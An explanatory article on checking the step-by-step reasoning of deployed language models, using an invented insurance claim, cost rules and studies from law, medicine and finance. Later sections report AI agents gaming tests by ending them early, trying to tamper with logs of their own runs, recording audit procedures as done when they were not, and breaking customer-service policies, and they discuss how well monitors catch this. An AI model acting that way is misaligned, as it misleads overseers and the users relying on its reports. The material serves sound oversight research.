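# Checking the intermediate reasoning of deployed language models

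## What it means to check a model's reasoning steps

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. This intermediate text is usually called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. A reader who sees both calculations can check each one and find where any mistake was made, rather than only comparing the final 9 with a known answer, if there is one.

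"Reasoning record" here means whatever the checker is given to inspect: the chain of thought itself, a summary that the model's provider releases in its place, a structured justification, or a log of actions taken by an agent, a model that acts through software, for instance by querying a database or sending a payment. A step is one unit of the record that the checker judges on its own. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that simple rules, such as cutting at every sentence or blank line, give steps of uneven size because the layout depends on the text used to train the model. Some researchers use a language model to divide the record instead.

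A verifier is any person, program or model that judges a step or an answer. An outcome check tests only whether the final answer is right, while a process check tests whether the individual steps are right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its model's output where the two disagree. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask two times whenever he goes out. Its answer, 12, is correct, but its steps include the claims that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", so the solution passes an outcome check and fails a process check.

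For some tasks the steps are also part of what the user asked for. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) point to a benchmark that simulates customer service. In one case, a telecom company's rules require an agent to make certain checks before it changes a customer's data plan. The benchmark's accuracy score depends only on whether the agent makes the change correctly, so skipping the required checks doesn't lower the score.

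### Where the idea came from

Models were writing out steps before anyone proposed judging the steps one at a time. Wei and colleagues trace the practice to work by Ling and colleagues in 2017, and the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions the "scratchpads" on which Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations. In October 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to score solutions to school mathematics problems. Their labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, and they acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would count as correct. In April 2022 Ought, an organisation working on AI for literature review, made a general case for judging the process in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). The essay used the example of the James Webb Space Telescope,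 which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because similar telescopes had worked before. Ought wanted the same sort of trust for tasks like long-range forecasting, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, and worried that systems trained on outcomes would learn to game the measure. In November 2022 Uesato and colleagues published what they believed was the first empirical paper on the distinction between judging outcomes and judging the process. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released 800,000 human labels for individual steps. These papers use the terms outcome and process "supervision", which refer to training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) explains process supervision as rewarding each correct step of reasoning instead of only the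 correct final answer. The same distinction applies outside training, when an answer is about to take effect.

### An invented insurance claim

Consider an invented case. A customer's kitchen floor is ruined, and an insurer has a language model settle the claim. The model has the damage report and the policy, and it writes:

1. According to the report, the cause was water from a burst pipe.
2. Clause 4 of the policy, on escaping water, covers this damage.
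3. The floor cost 4,000 dollars. The policy depreciates flooring by 20%, which leaves 3,200 dollars.
4. The customer bears an excess of 500 dollars, which leaves 2,700 dollars.
5. No exclusion applies.

It then orders a payment of 2,700 dollars. Suppose that all of this is right.

The model could instead cite clause 6, on storm damage, in step 2. Both clauses have the same depreciation and excess, so steps 3 and 4 would give the same results and the payment would still be correct. But the letter to the customer would give the wrong ground, and the same confusion would cost somebody money on a later claim where the clauses differ. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem.

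In another version, steps 1 to 4 are correct, but the policy excludes water damage in a home left empty for more than 60 days, and according to the report, the owners had been away for three months. So step 5 is false, and the correct payment is zero.

| Version | Correct payment | Compare with a human adjuster's own decision | Redo the arithmetic | Check each step against report and policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
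| All steps right | 2,700 | passes | passes | passes |
| Wrong clause | 2,700 | passes | passes | fails at step 2 |
| Missed exclusion | 0 | fails | passes | fails at step 5, if the checker reads every exclusion |

The comparison with an adjuster's decision is the only real outcome check in the table, and it is mostly unavailable in live use because an insurer that already had the adjuster's figure would have little need for the model's. Redoing the arithmetic takes much less effort, but all three versions pass that check.

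Step 5 is harder to check than the others because it claims that nothing is missing. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls the general difficulty a "completeness blind spot". Many common checks can confirm that a proposed item holds but cannot show that no item was left out. For example, putting 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but does not show that −3 is another. Completeness is somewhat easier to check in an insurance policy than in an open-ended setting because the policy's exclusions form a finite list, though deciding whether each one fits the facts still takes judgement. If the model had left step 5 out altogether, the problem would be worse, because every written step would be correct and a checker who read only those steps would find no error, even though the payment was wrong. A process check therefore needs some idea of which steps should be there.

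### What counts as a correct step

A reasoning step can be correct in several senses, and verifiers differ in which of them they test. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into four. A step is grounded if it is true to the material the model was given, so writing "storm" in step 1 when the report describes a burst pipe would make that step ungrounded. A step is valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it relies on, so "subtract 800 dollars" in step 3 would be incoherent if no earlier step had introduced that amount, even though 800 is the right amount. It has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer.

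The wrong-clause version shows why it matters which of these a verifier scores. One common way to measure utility is to estimate how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from a given step. That likelihood is still high after the wrong clause, because both clauses lead to 2,700 dollars. A verifier that scores utility could therefore give step 2 a good mark, while one that scores validity should reject it.

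Checkers also have to decide how to label the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first step containing a major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect. By that convention, steps 3 and 4 of the wrong-clause version are incorrect, even though their arithmetic is right. A checker who judges each step by itself would pass both. Both conventions are reasonable, but error counts made under one can't be compared with counts made under the other. Lightman and colleagues added a neutral label for doubtful cases, such as steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions.

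### Three questions about the same text

People hope to learn whether a model's reasoning is correct and whether the written steps produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Some also look for signs that the model is doing something it should not. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs.

Each can hold without the others. If the model really did rely on the storm clause, its record is faithful but wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) allows for this combination by separating the faithfulness of a trace from its validity. If the model instead took the figure from a note in the claim file reading "customer expects about 2,700" and wrote five sound steps to fit it, those steps are correct but unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test for this, which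 is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. With depreciation at 30%, the payment should fall to 2,300 dollars. If the model still answers 2,700, the written calculation probably didn't determine its answer. A checker who looks only for errors in the settlement would also miss misconduct, such as an agent getting all five steps right but opening the customer's medical file along the way, which it has no legitimate reason to read.

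(The vocabulary is treacherous here. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers use "faithfulness" for consistency with the source text or the previous steps, which is close to what groundedness and validity mean above.)

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use two case studies to argue that evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for another. In one study, they added a line to exam questions saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitoring model then correctly judged whether the hint had swayed the answer in all 22 cases. But a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, so the result is no evidence that the written reasoning helped the monitor, let alone that it was faithful.

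In their other study, a jury of three language models judged analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. In this paper's terms that is a test of monitorability, because Li and colleagues let a monitor's target be any property, but the jury had to judge correctness. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the models tested, their verdict of correct, partly correct or incorrect matched the human label 42% of the time; calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. The jury accepted one analysis that blamed a memory overflow on null characters embedded in the text. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the overflow as described cannot happen. The jury had enough information to see that the claim was false, whether or not the model had honestly reported its own thinking.

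What follows is mainly about correctness, but faithfulness determines how much a verdict on correctness is worth, and it matters more for some steps than for others. Anyone can check steps 3 and 4 of the insurance claim by redoing the sum, which comes to 2,700 dollars however the model arrived at it. In step 5, a checker who reads "no exclusion applies" and sees nothing against it is partly trusting that the model compared the exclusions with the report. If the model produces that sentence at the end of every claim, the checker learns little about this claim or the next one by approving it.

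### What the verdict is for

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the uses of step verdicts into training and run time. Run-time uses are worth dividing further into choosing among several candidate answers and stopping a single answer, because these require different things of a verifier.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce output that gets more reward. The verdict usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to give scores. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether final answers were right, while a process reward model is trained on labels for the steps. The verifier's mistakes are dangerous here because the model learns from them. If the verifier accepts the storm clause whenever the payment is correct, the reward won't discourage the model from citing it.

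In best-of-N selection, the system samples several solutions to the same problem and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem. The verifier only has to rank the solutions, so scoring them all too high by the same amount doesn't change which one it picks. But if all 100 settlements overlook the 60-day exclusion, the selected one will too, because selection can't add what every draft lacks.

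To decide whether to stop or escalate an answer in live use, a checker must judge that answer on its own rather than against others. The simplest way is to set a minimum score. Uesato and colleagues, who used reward models for all three purposes, let their system decline to answer when its selected solution scored too low. Newer systems intervene while the model is still writing. In *SAFE* (2026), a method for questions that require combining facts from several passages, a verifier checks each proposed step against the passages and returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error and guidance for revising the step. The model continues only once the step has passed or the model has revised it.

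The interwhen system of Bhat and colleagues runs its checks in parallel with the model's reasoning, so they add almost no delay when the reasoning is sound. When a check finds a violation, the system discards what the model has written since the point of the check and has it resume from there with the verifier's feedback. Actions that change something outside the model, such as writing to a database, wait until the check is done. If the checks still fail after five corrections, the system returns "No solution". With a system like this, the insurer would not pay out the 2,700 dollars until the verifier had passed the steps, and a claim that ended in "No solution" could go to a human handler.

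## Deciding whether a task needs its steps checked

Checking steps costs money, slows the work down and sometimes blocks a good answer, so whether it is worth doing depends on the task. Five questions, taken in order, are enough to decide many cases, and a short cost calculation helps with the rest.

### Questions to ask of the task

Whether a task needs its steps checked depends partly on whether anyone can easily test the result before it does harm. A developer can run a program against its tests and discard it if it fails, but an insurer can test a settlement of 2,700 dollars only by having an adjuster redo the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks the available tests by strength. Formal proof checkers come first, then executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's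 own opinion near the bottom. The survey's example of a strong test comes from FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator runs each one before accepting it. Its example of a weak test comes from ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it graded its own work. Some tests come too late, as when the market shows whether a stock tip was good only after the client has bought the stock.

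The decision also depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and whether anyone could undo it. An insurer that overpays may get the money back, but nobody can recall a leaked medical file. Someone has to notice even a reversible error before it can be corrected, so the estimate of harm should include whatever happens in the meantime.

The length of the chain also matters. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error spoils the answer, a 5-step chain gives a right answer 95% of the time, a 20-step chain 82% and a 100-step chain 37%. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, calls this a "weakest link" problem, because one wrong intermediate number can ruin an otherwise flawless deduction. The calculation is crude, since models sometimes correct themselves and some errors don't matter. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) provides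 a little direct evidence. It tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 clinical exam cases. The model got 93% right, and its longer responses were more likely to be wrong. That finding rests on seven errors, and hard cases may cause both the length and the mistakes. Longer chains also produce more false alarms. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step answers.

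Whether a task needs its steps checked depends partly on whether the reasons are part of the product. A mathematician who asks for a proof already has the conclusion and wants the steps. A court owes the parties its reasons as well as its ruling. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, rank good legal reasoning above correctly predicting the court's decision, because sound reasons are what make judicial bodies legitimate. In medicine, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give a correct answer a low reasoning score if its reasoning is materially invalid.

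Finally, the decision depends on whether anyone will reuse the method. Suppose the insurer turns the settlement that cited the storm clause into a template for 1,000 claims, and in 3% of them the two clauses lead to payments 500 dollars apart. The mistake cost nothing in the original settlement, but it would cost 15,000 dollars across the 1,000 claims.

An early, thorough test of the result that is easy to run is usually enough if the reasons don't matter in themselves and nobody will reuse the method. Otherwise, numerical estimates help in deciding whether to check the steps.

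### A break-even rule

Six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- e is the share of answers that are wrong and that an outcome check would miss.
- d is the catch rate, the share of those answers that the process check flags.
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of all other answers that it flags.
- L is the loss from one undetected error.
- r is the cost of handling one flag.
- c is the cost of running the check on one answer.

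Both d and f are rates for whole answers here, not for single steps. For each answer checked, the chance of catching an error that would otherwise have got through is e·d, so the check saves e·d·L on average. It also produces flags. True ones arise at the rate e·d and false ones at the rate (1−e)·f, and each costs r to handle. The check therefore pays for itself when

e·d·L > c + r·[e·d + (1−e)·f]

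If e = 2%, d = 70%, f = 5%, r = 15 dollars and c = 0.20 dollars, the right side is about 1.15 dollars. For a loss of 2,700 dollars, the left side is 37.80 dollars, so the check is worth running. For a loss of 20 dollars, the left side is 0.28 dollars, so the check costs about four times what it saves. The two sides are equal at a loss of about 82 dollars.

Most of the 1.15 dollars pays for people to review correct answers, because out of 1,000 answers the check flags 14 errors and 49 correct answers. Rarer errors make that share larger and also raise the break-even loss, which goes from 82 dollars when e is 2% to about 690 dollars when e is 0.2%.

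The answers to the five questions affect these quantities. A good test of the result lowers e, and a long chain tends to raise e, f and c. L is lower if an error can be undone and higher if the method will be reused. If the reasons are part of the product, a right answer with bad reasons has to count towards e. The rule also assumes that whoever handles a flag fixes the error if the flag is true and leaves the answer alone if it is false. If a false flag delays a patient's treatment, that harm belongs in the cost of handling the flag.

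Published figures for d and f can be much worse than the ones above. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier for financial answers on 357 multi-step analyses by AI agents, of which 190 were wrong. In this verifier, a language model picks out the figures and their context, and fixed rules then check details such as the source, reporting period and formula. It rejected 135 of the 190 wrong answers (71%) but also 65 of the 167 right ones (39%). A plain language-model judge, asked only to accept or reject, rejected only 12 of the right answers (7%), but it accepted 120 of the wrong ones, so it caught at most 37% of them.

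Which checker is better depends on the size of the loss. With e at 2% and the same costs as before, the judge becomes worth using at a loss of about 190 dollars and FinVerify at about 430. FinVerify's higher catch rate makes up for its extra false alarms only above roughly 700 dollars. These thresholds are illustrative, because Guan and colleagues derived their error categories from the same 190 wrong answers, and their system had access to filing tables that the judge did not. The calculation also leaves out the 67 answers on which FinVerify gave no verdict, which somebody would have to handle.

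### How often right answers rest on wrong reasons

The hardest quantity to estimate is e, especially when it includes right answers with bad reasons. Estimates of how common such answers are in law, medicine and finance differ widely across several recent studies, partly because the studies count different things.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt in law. The researchers gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, along with the relevant rules, and judged every premise in the models' reasoning. GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, but only 44.5% both correctly and with every premise sound. About 40% of its right answers therefore contained a faulty premise.

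The 40% figure is probably too high. GPT-4o judged its own arguments, and in a comparison with human labels on other models' reasoning it marked only 86% to 94% of sound premises as sound. Its arguments had between five and six premises on average, so if the false alarms were independent, it would wrongly flag between 30% and 56% of sound arguments. It also counted true but irrelevant premises as errors. Human evaluators, who read 30 arguments from each of four models, found a much smaller gap for GPT-4-turbo between right answers (60%) and right answers with sound premises (50%), which means that 3 of its 18 right answers had a flaw. The automatic judge's figures for the same model, on the full set of questions, were 72.5% and 41.7%. A team planning legal checks would do better to assume that one in six right answers has flawed reasoning than to assume 40%, though a sample of 18 answers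 is too small to settle much.

Raina and colleagues studied a newer model, GPT-5.4, on European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared its reasoning on 22 cases with the court's own and rated it. The reasoning averaged 4.45 out of 5 for comprehensiveness with a prompt that set out the court's method step by step, and 3.95 with a plain prompt. But the model's predictions matched the court's rulings in 77% of cases with the detailed prompt and 82% with the plain one, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, although Raina and colleagues did not count how many correct predictions had wrong reasons.

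*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 468 medical cases with a simulated patient. The models started with little more than the main complaint and had to ask for everything else, including test results. They also had to support their diagnosis with evidence they had obtained. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly but met the strict evidence standard in only 42.5%.

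Zhan and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that Gemini gave a correct but unsupported diagnosis in about 7% of cases, but that figure is better read as a minimum. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, scored higher on evidence (51.3%) than on diagnosis (48.3%), so a case could evidently get full marks for evidence with a wrong diagnosis. If that also happened with Gemini, more than 7% of its cases had a correct diagnosis without full support. Missing evidence is also a less serious fault than a false step. A doctor may recognise a disease before completing the work-up, but a colleague who has to approve the diagnosis would still want to see the missing test.

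*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) is the finance study with the most current models. It tested three agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

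Zhu and colleagues use "right number, wrong account" for a figure that passes a check of digits and arithmetic against the source but refers to the wrong entity, period, unit or other attribute, or comes from the wrong inputs. Between 95% and 99% of each agent's scored figures passed the check, but 5% to 15% passed it with one of these faults. On filings in which investment managers report their shareholdings, the share was 17% to 34%. Most of these faulty figures were also wrong answers, and a comparison with the reference answer would have rejected 337 of the 374 that had one. The other 37, under 1% of all scored figures, were right answers with a wrong basis. The 5% to 15% still matters in live use, where there is no reference answer and the obvious easy check is whether the number appears in the source.

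Measurements like these depend heavily on the scoring program. After Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in theirs, the share of Claude's figures that passed the check on what each number refers to rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. A financial analyst later reviewed a sample of claims from all three agents. When the sample was weighted to represent the full set, 88.0% of claims passed that check by the analyst's labels and 90.6% by the program's.

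### The case for checking only the outcome

If a test measures what the user wants, the steps behind the result matter little. A program that passes thorough tests is useful even if the model's written reasoning was muddled.

Some evidence also suggests that good answers and good reasoning go together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored both for 3,033 case-model pairs across ten models and found a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same ordering on both. The two scores never differed by three points or more. Checking diagnoses may therefore be roughly enough to check reasoning across many cases and models, but someone reviewing a single case needs to know whether that explanation is sound. *CLExEval* (2026) suggests that wrong answers can still come with plausible explanations. It found a correlation of 0.69 between the precision of a diagnosis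 and the depth of its justification, yet GPT-4o-mini's justifications never scored below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Checking steps may also do little to help pick the right answer. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) paired 195 solutions that reached the right answer with 195 that did not, and had a blinded model critic look for errors. The critic refuted all 195 wrong-answer solutions and 181 of the right-answer ones, and it gave both solutions the same score in 177 pairs. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on right-answer solutions and agreed with all of them. The study selected these solutions for audit, so the 181 out of 195 does not estimate how often geometry solutions are unsound in general.

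Whether this result favors checking only final answers depends on whether the user also needs the reasoning. Someone who wants only the numerical answer learns almost nothing from that critic. For someone who wants a proof, checking only answers would have worked badly, because it would have accepted 181 solutions that the critic rejected.

In live use there is no known answer to compare with, so people often ask a model the same question several times and trust the most common answer, which works fairly well. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) compared this with a method that also looks for conflicts between the written lines of reasoning. Across eight datasets and six older models, adding the check for conflicts improved F1, a combined measure of catching errors and avoiding false alarms, by a modest 5.1% on average over counting answers alone.

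Majority voting fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined mathematics problems where the majority answer was wrong but a minority had it right. Auditing the points where the lines of reasoning diverged recovered the right answer on 65% of these school problems and 82% of these competition problems. Where the majority was right, auditing replaced its answer with a wrong one on about 3% of school problems and 8% of competition problems. For auditing to raise overall accuracy, there must therefore be at least one problem that only a minority gets right for every 24 that the majority gets right among school problems, and one for every 10 among competition problems.

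The cost of false alarms is perhaps the best practical argument for leaving steps alone. In another of Guan and colleagues' tests, on figures from company filings, the language-model judge wrongly rejected 247 of roughly 500 right answers. No one would keep a check like that switched on for long. FinVerify, which could look up the filed figures, wrongly rejected 17. The argument therefore has much less force where a verifier has something authoritative to check against. (Theory that compares outcome and process supervision is about training, and comes up later with reward models.)

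### Eight tasks compared

The entries below are typical answers to the five questions, and a particular deployment may differ.

| Task | Test before harm? | Cost of a missed error | Chain | Are reasons part of the product? | Is the method reused? | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code with good tests | Yes | Low before release | Long | Rarely | Often | Whatever the tests don't reach |
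| Code without tests | Not yet | Varies | Long | Rarely | Often | Write tests, then check the rest |
| Medical advice | Seldom | Sometimes permanent harm | Medium | Yes | If it becomes a protocol | Facts, doses, missing evidence |
| Legal drafting | No | High once filed | Medium | Yes | In templates | Every citation and what it supports |
| Financial analysis | In part | Grows with the sum at stake | Long | In audits, yes | In spreadsheets | Source, period, unit and formula |
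| Mathematical proof | If formal | Later work may rest on it | Long | Entirely | As a basis for other proofs | Every step |
| Customer service | In part | Usually small | Short | What the customer is told | Across many customers | Required checks, statements of policy |
| Irreversible actions | Only by simulation | High and final | Often long | Sometimes | Sometimes | Every precondition, before acting |

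For code, the easiest improvement is often a better outcome check. Tests written from the specification by someone other than the model that wrote the program lower e for that program and every later version. Code can be available without such tests. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% came with what a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Some coding agents also choose which steps to check, which a later section covers.

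Medical advice usually justifies a check because L is large, even though a clinician's time makes each flag expensive to review. The models' explanations also can't be trusted without checking. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed the explanations that models gave when reading electrocardiogram images for signs of a heart attack. They judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 to be completely incorrect.

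Legal drafting is unusual in that one of its worst errors is easy to detect. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models cited in their essays. OpenAI's o3 had invented 34.7% of its citations, and still 22.8% when the prompt included worked examples and the relevant law. Looking up whether a statute exists takes seconds. Deciding whether it supports the argument takes a lawyer, and is worth the money because, as *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) puts it, being able to verify a legal conclusion is often as important as its being true. (Some legal uses also fall into risk classes set by law, which the section on risk tiers takes up.)

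Redoing the sums, the natural first check in financial analysis, may catch very little. Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause, and nobody checked its labels. In 145 answers the evidence was missing, was wrong or did not support the figure, in 32 the definition, method or interpretation was wrong, and in only 2 the arithmetic was wrong. Simple checks are still useful for some errors. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports averages of two indicators that did not lie between the two values, which one line of code would catch.

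Reasons matter more in auditing than in any other part of finance. When human auditors reviewed agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), they found that agents had confirmed amounts against a report the client had prepared instead of a bank statement. The amounts may well be right, but an audit is supposed to confirm them from independent evidence. The agents also recorded procedures as done when they lacked the information needed to do them.

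Outcome checks can miss violations even in customer service, which looks like the easiest case for them because each error is small and a company can usually put it right. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined simulated airline and retail conversations that a benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model, involved some violation, such as breaking a policy, misstating one or inventing details. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and also served as the judge, but manual inspection confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases it had flagged. The paper weights all violations equally, so a slightly wrong account of the refund rules counts as much as a forbidden cancellation.

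Still, this changes the result for small losses. At e = 2%, checking for a 20-dollar loss was a waste of money. If 27% of apparently successful conversations contain a violation, and each violation really costs 20 dollars, the two sides of the rule become 3.78 and 3.58 dollars, and the check is barely worth its cost. A company unsure of either number could check a sample of conversations first.

When an action can't be undone, testing its outcome comes too late, so the check has to examine the agent's reasons for acting. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) proposes auditing an agent's beliefs before it acts on them, for faults such as missing assumptions, invalid preconditions and circular reasoning. It is often easier to delay the action so that it can still be cancelled. If an agent's payment waits an hour before it leaves the account, or its email stays in a drafts folder until someone sends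 it, an error found in that time does little harm, and a less thorough check may be enough.

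## Getting a reasoning record that is worth checking

A deployer that wants to check the steps a model took on a task often can't get a full record of them. Many commercial providers withhold part of what their models write, and even a complete chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer.

### What a deployer can obtain

The fullest record is the raw chain of thought. A company can keep every word a model writes if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. If a provider hosts the model, the company sees only what the provider sends. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared OpenAI's models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2 Thinking, three outside models that gave access to their full reasoning. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are open-weight, and Anthropic had already replaced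 Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models by then.

Providers that withhold the raw text often return a summary of it. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that summaries had replaced Gemini's raw reasoning, which the user had relied on to catch the model's misreadings of a request. A summary of the reasoning about the insurance claim might read "I identified the cause, consulted the policy and calculated the payment", which contains nothing that a checker could find false. If a summary contains an error, the checker can't tell whether it was also in the raw reasoning. Access can also change while a product is in use, so a deployer should read the documentation for the exact model version and look at some real responses before building a check that relies on the reasoning.

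There is a safety argument for withholding the raw text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, does not recommend public disclosure of internal chains of thought, because developers might then feel pressure to sanitise them. If the Forum is right, withholding the reasoning helps keep it informative, but deployers cannot read it.

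Any deployer can ask a model to justify its answer afterwards. The justification will usually be shorter and tidier than a raw chain of thought, but because the model has already answered, it may be a defence of the 2,700 dollars rather than an account of how the model got there. OpenAI tried something similar, asking models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their original reasoning was still in context. This helped a monitor, a model that reads the record for signs of some behaviour. It helped less when the monitor got only the follow-up answers and not the new chain of thought, and those answers are all a deployer without access to the chain of thought gets. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user".

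In a structured trace, the model fills in a form designed by the deployer. For an insurance claim, the form could have fields for the cause of damage, the page of the report that gives it, the clause that applies and a finding on each exclusion. A program can then compare many of the entries with the documents, as the next section explains. The trace leaves out any reasoning that the form has no field for, and a compulsory field can lead the model to write an entry even if it hasn't done the work the entry is supposed to record.

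An action log lists what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the payments it ordered. It is the best evidence of what happened, as long as the software around the agent writes it and the agent can't edit it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

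A log would record that the agent opened the policy and paid 2,700 dollars, but not its reasons, such as which clause it applied. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment that gives some idea of how much a monitor can miss without them. When a model ended its tests early so that they looked like a pass, a monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, compared with 95% for one that was also given its reasoning.

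### Cutting the record into steps

A checker has to divide the record into steps before judging each one, and how it divides the record affects the results. If the policy in the insurance example depreciates flooring by 30% but the model writes 20% in step 3, the payout is 2,700 dollars instead of 2,300.

Splitting the record at blank lines gives the five numbered steps. Splitting it at each claim gives eight, because step 3 contains a cost, a depreciation rate and a result, and step 4 contains an excess and a result. Splitting it at tool calls, the points where the agent uses other software, gives three: opening the report, opening the policy and ordering the payment. The table shows the share of correct steps under each split, using the two conventions described earlier for later steps.

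| Where to cut | Steps | Correct, judging each step by itself | Correct, counting everything after the first error as wrong | What the flag points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 3 | 67% | 67% | The payment |
| Blank lines | 5 | 80% | 40% | The paragraph on depreciation |
| Claims | 8 | 88% | 38% | The 20% rate |

The model made one mistake, but its score ranges from 38% to 88% depending on these choices. A minimum score of 75%, for example, would block this payment under some of them and allow it under others.

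Smaller steps make an error easier to locate but give the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. At the 5% false alarm rate used earlier, it will flag at least one step in 14% of sound records with three steps, 23% with five and 34% with eight. The real difference may be smaller, because a single claim is easier to judge than a paragraph, so the false alarm rate per step could fall.

Splitting reasoning into very small claims can also hide errors of inference. "The cause was a burst pipe" and "clause 6 covers storm damage" can both be true while the conclusion that clause 6 covers this floor is false. That conclusion has to be a separate step, and the checker has to judge it together with the claims it depends on. A language model that extracts the claims can drop or reword some of them, so it is worth keeping the original wording beside each one.

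Raw chains of thought are also hard to check because models change course as they write. A model might begin "This looks like storm damage under clause 6" and continue "No, the report describes a burst pipe, so clause 4 applies." A checker that splits the text into sentences and counts everything after the first error as wrong will reject a sound settlement because of a mistake the model corrected in the next sentence. Checking a retracted claim and its correction together as one step avoids this.

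For most tasks, a sensible step is the smallest piece of reasoning that a checker can compare with one source or recompute in one go. The deployer should decide how to divide the reasoning into steps before measuring a verifier, and then keep to that division, because per-step catch rates and false alarm rates apply only to the division they were measured on.

### Testing faithfulness and monitorability

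The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint. In the insurance example, a tester could add a note to the claim file reading "earlier adjuster approved 2,300 dollars", then run each claim several times with the note and several times without it. If the model pays 2,300 dollars much more often with the note, the note influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning ought to mention it. The tester needs the runs without the note because a model's answers vary from run to run even when the file stays the same.

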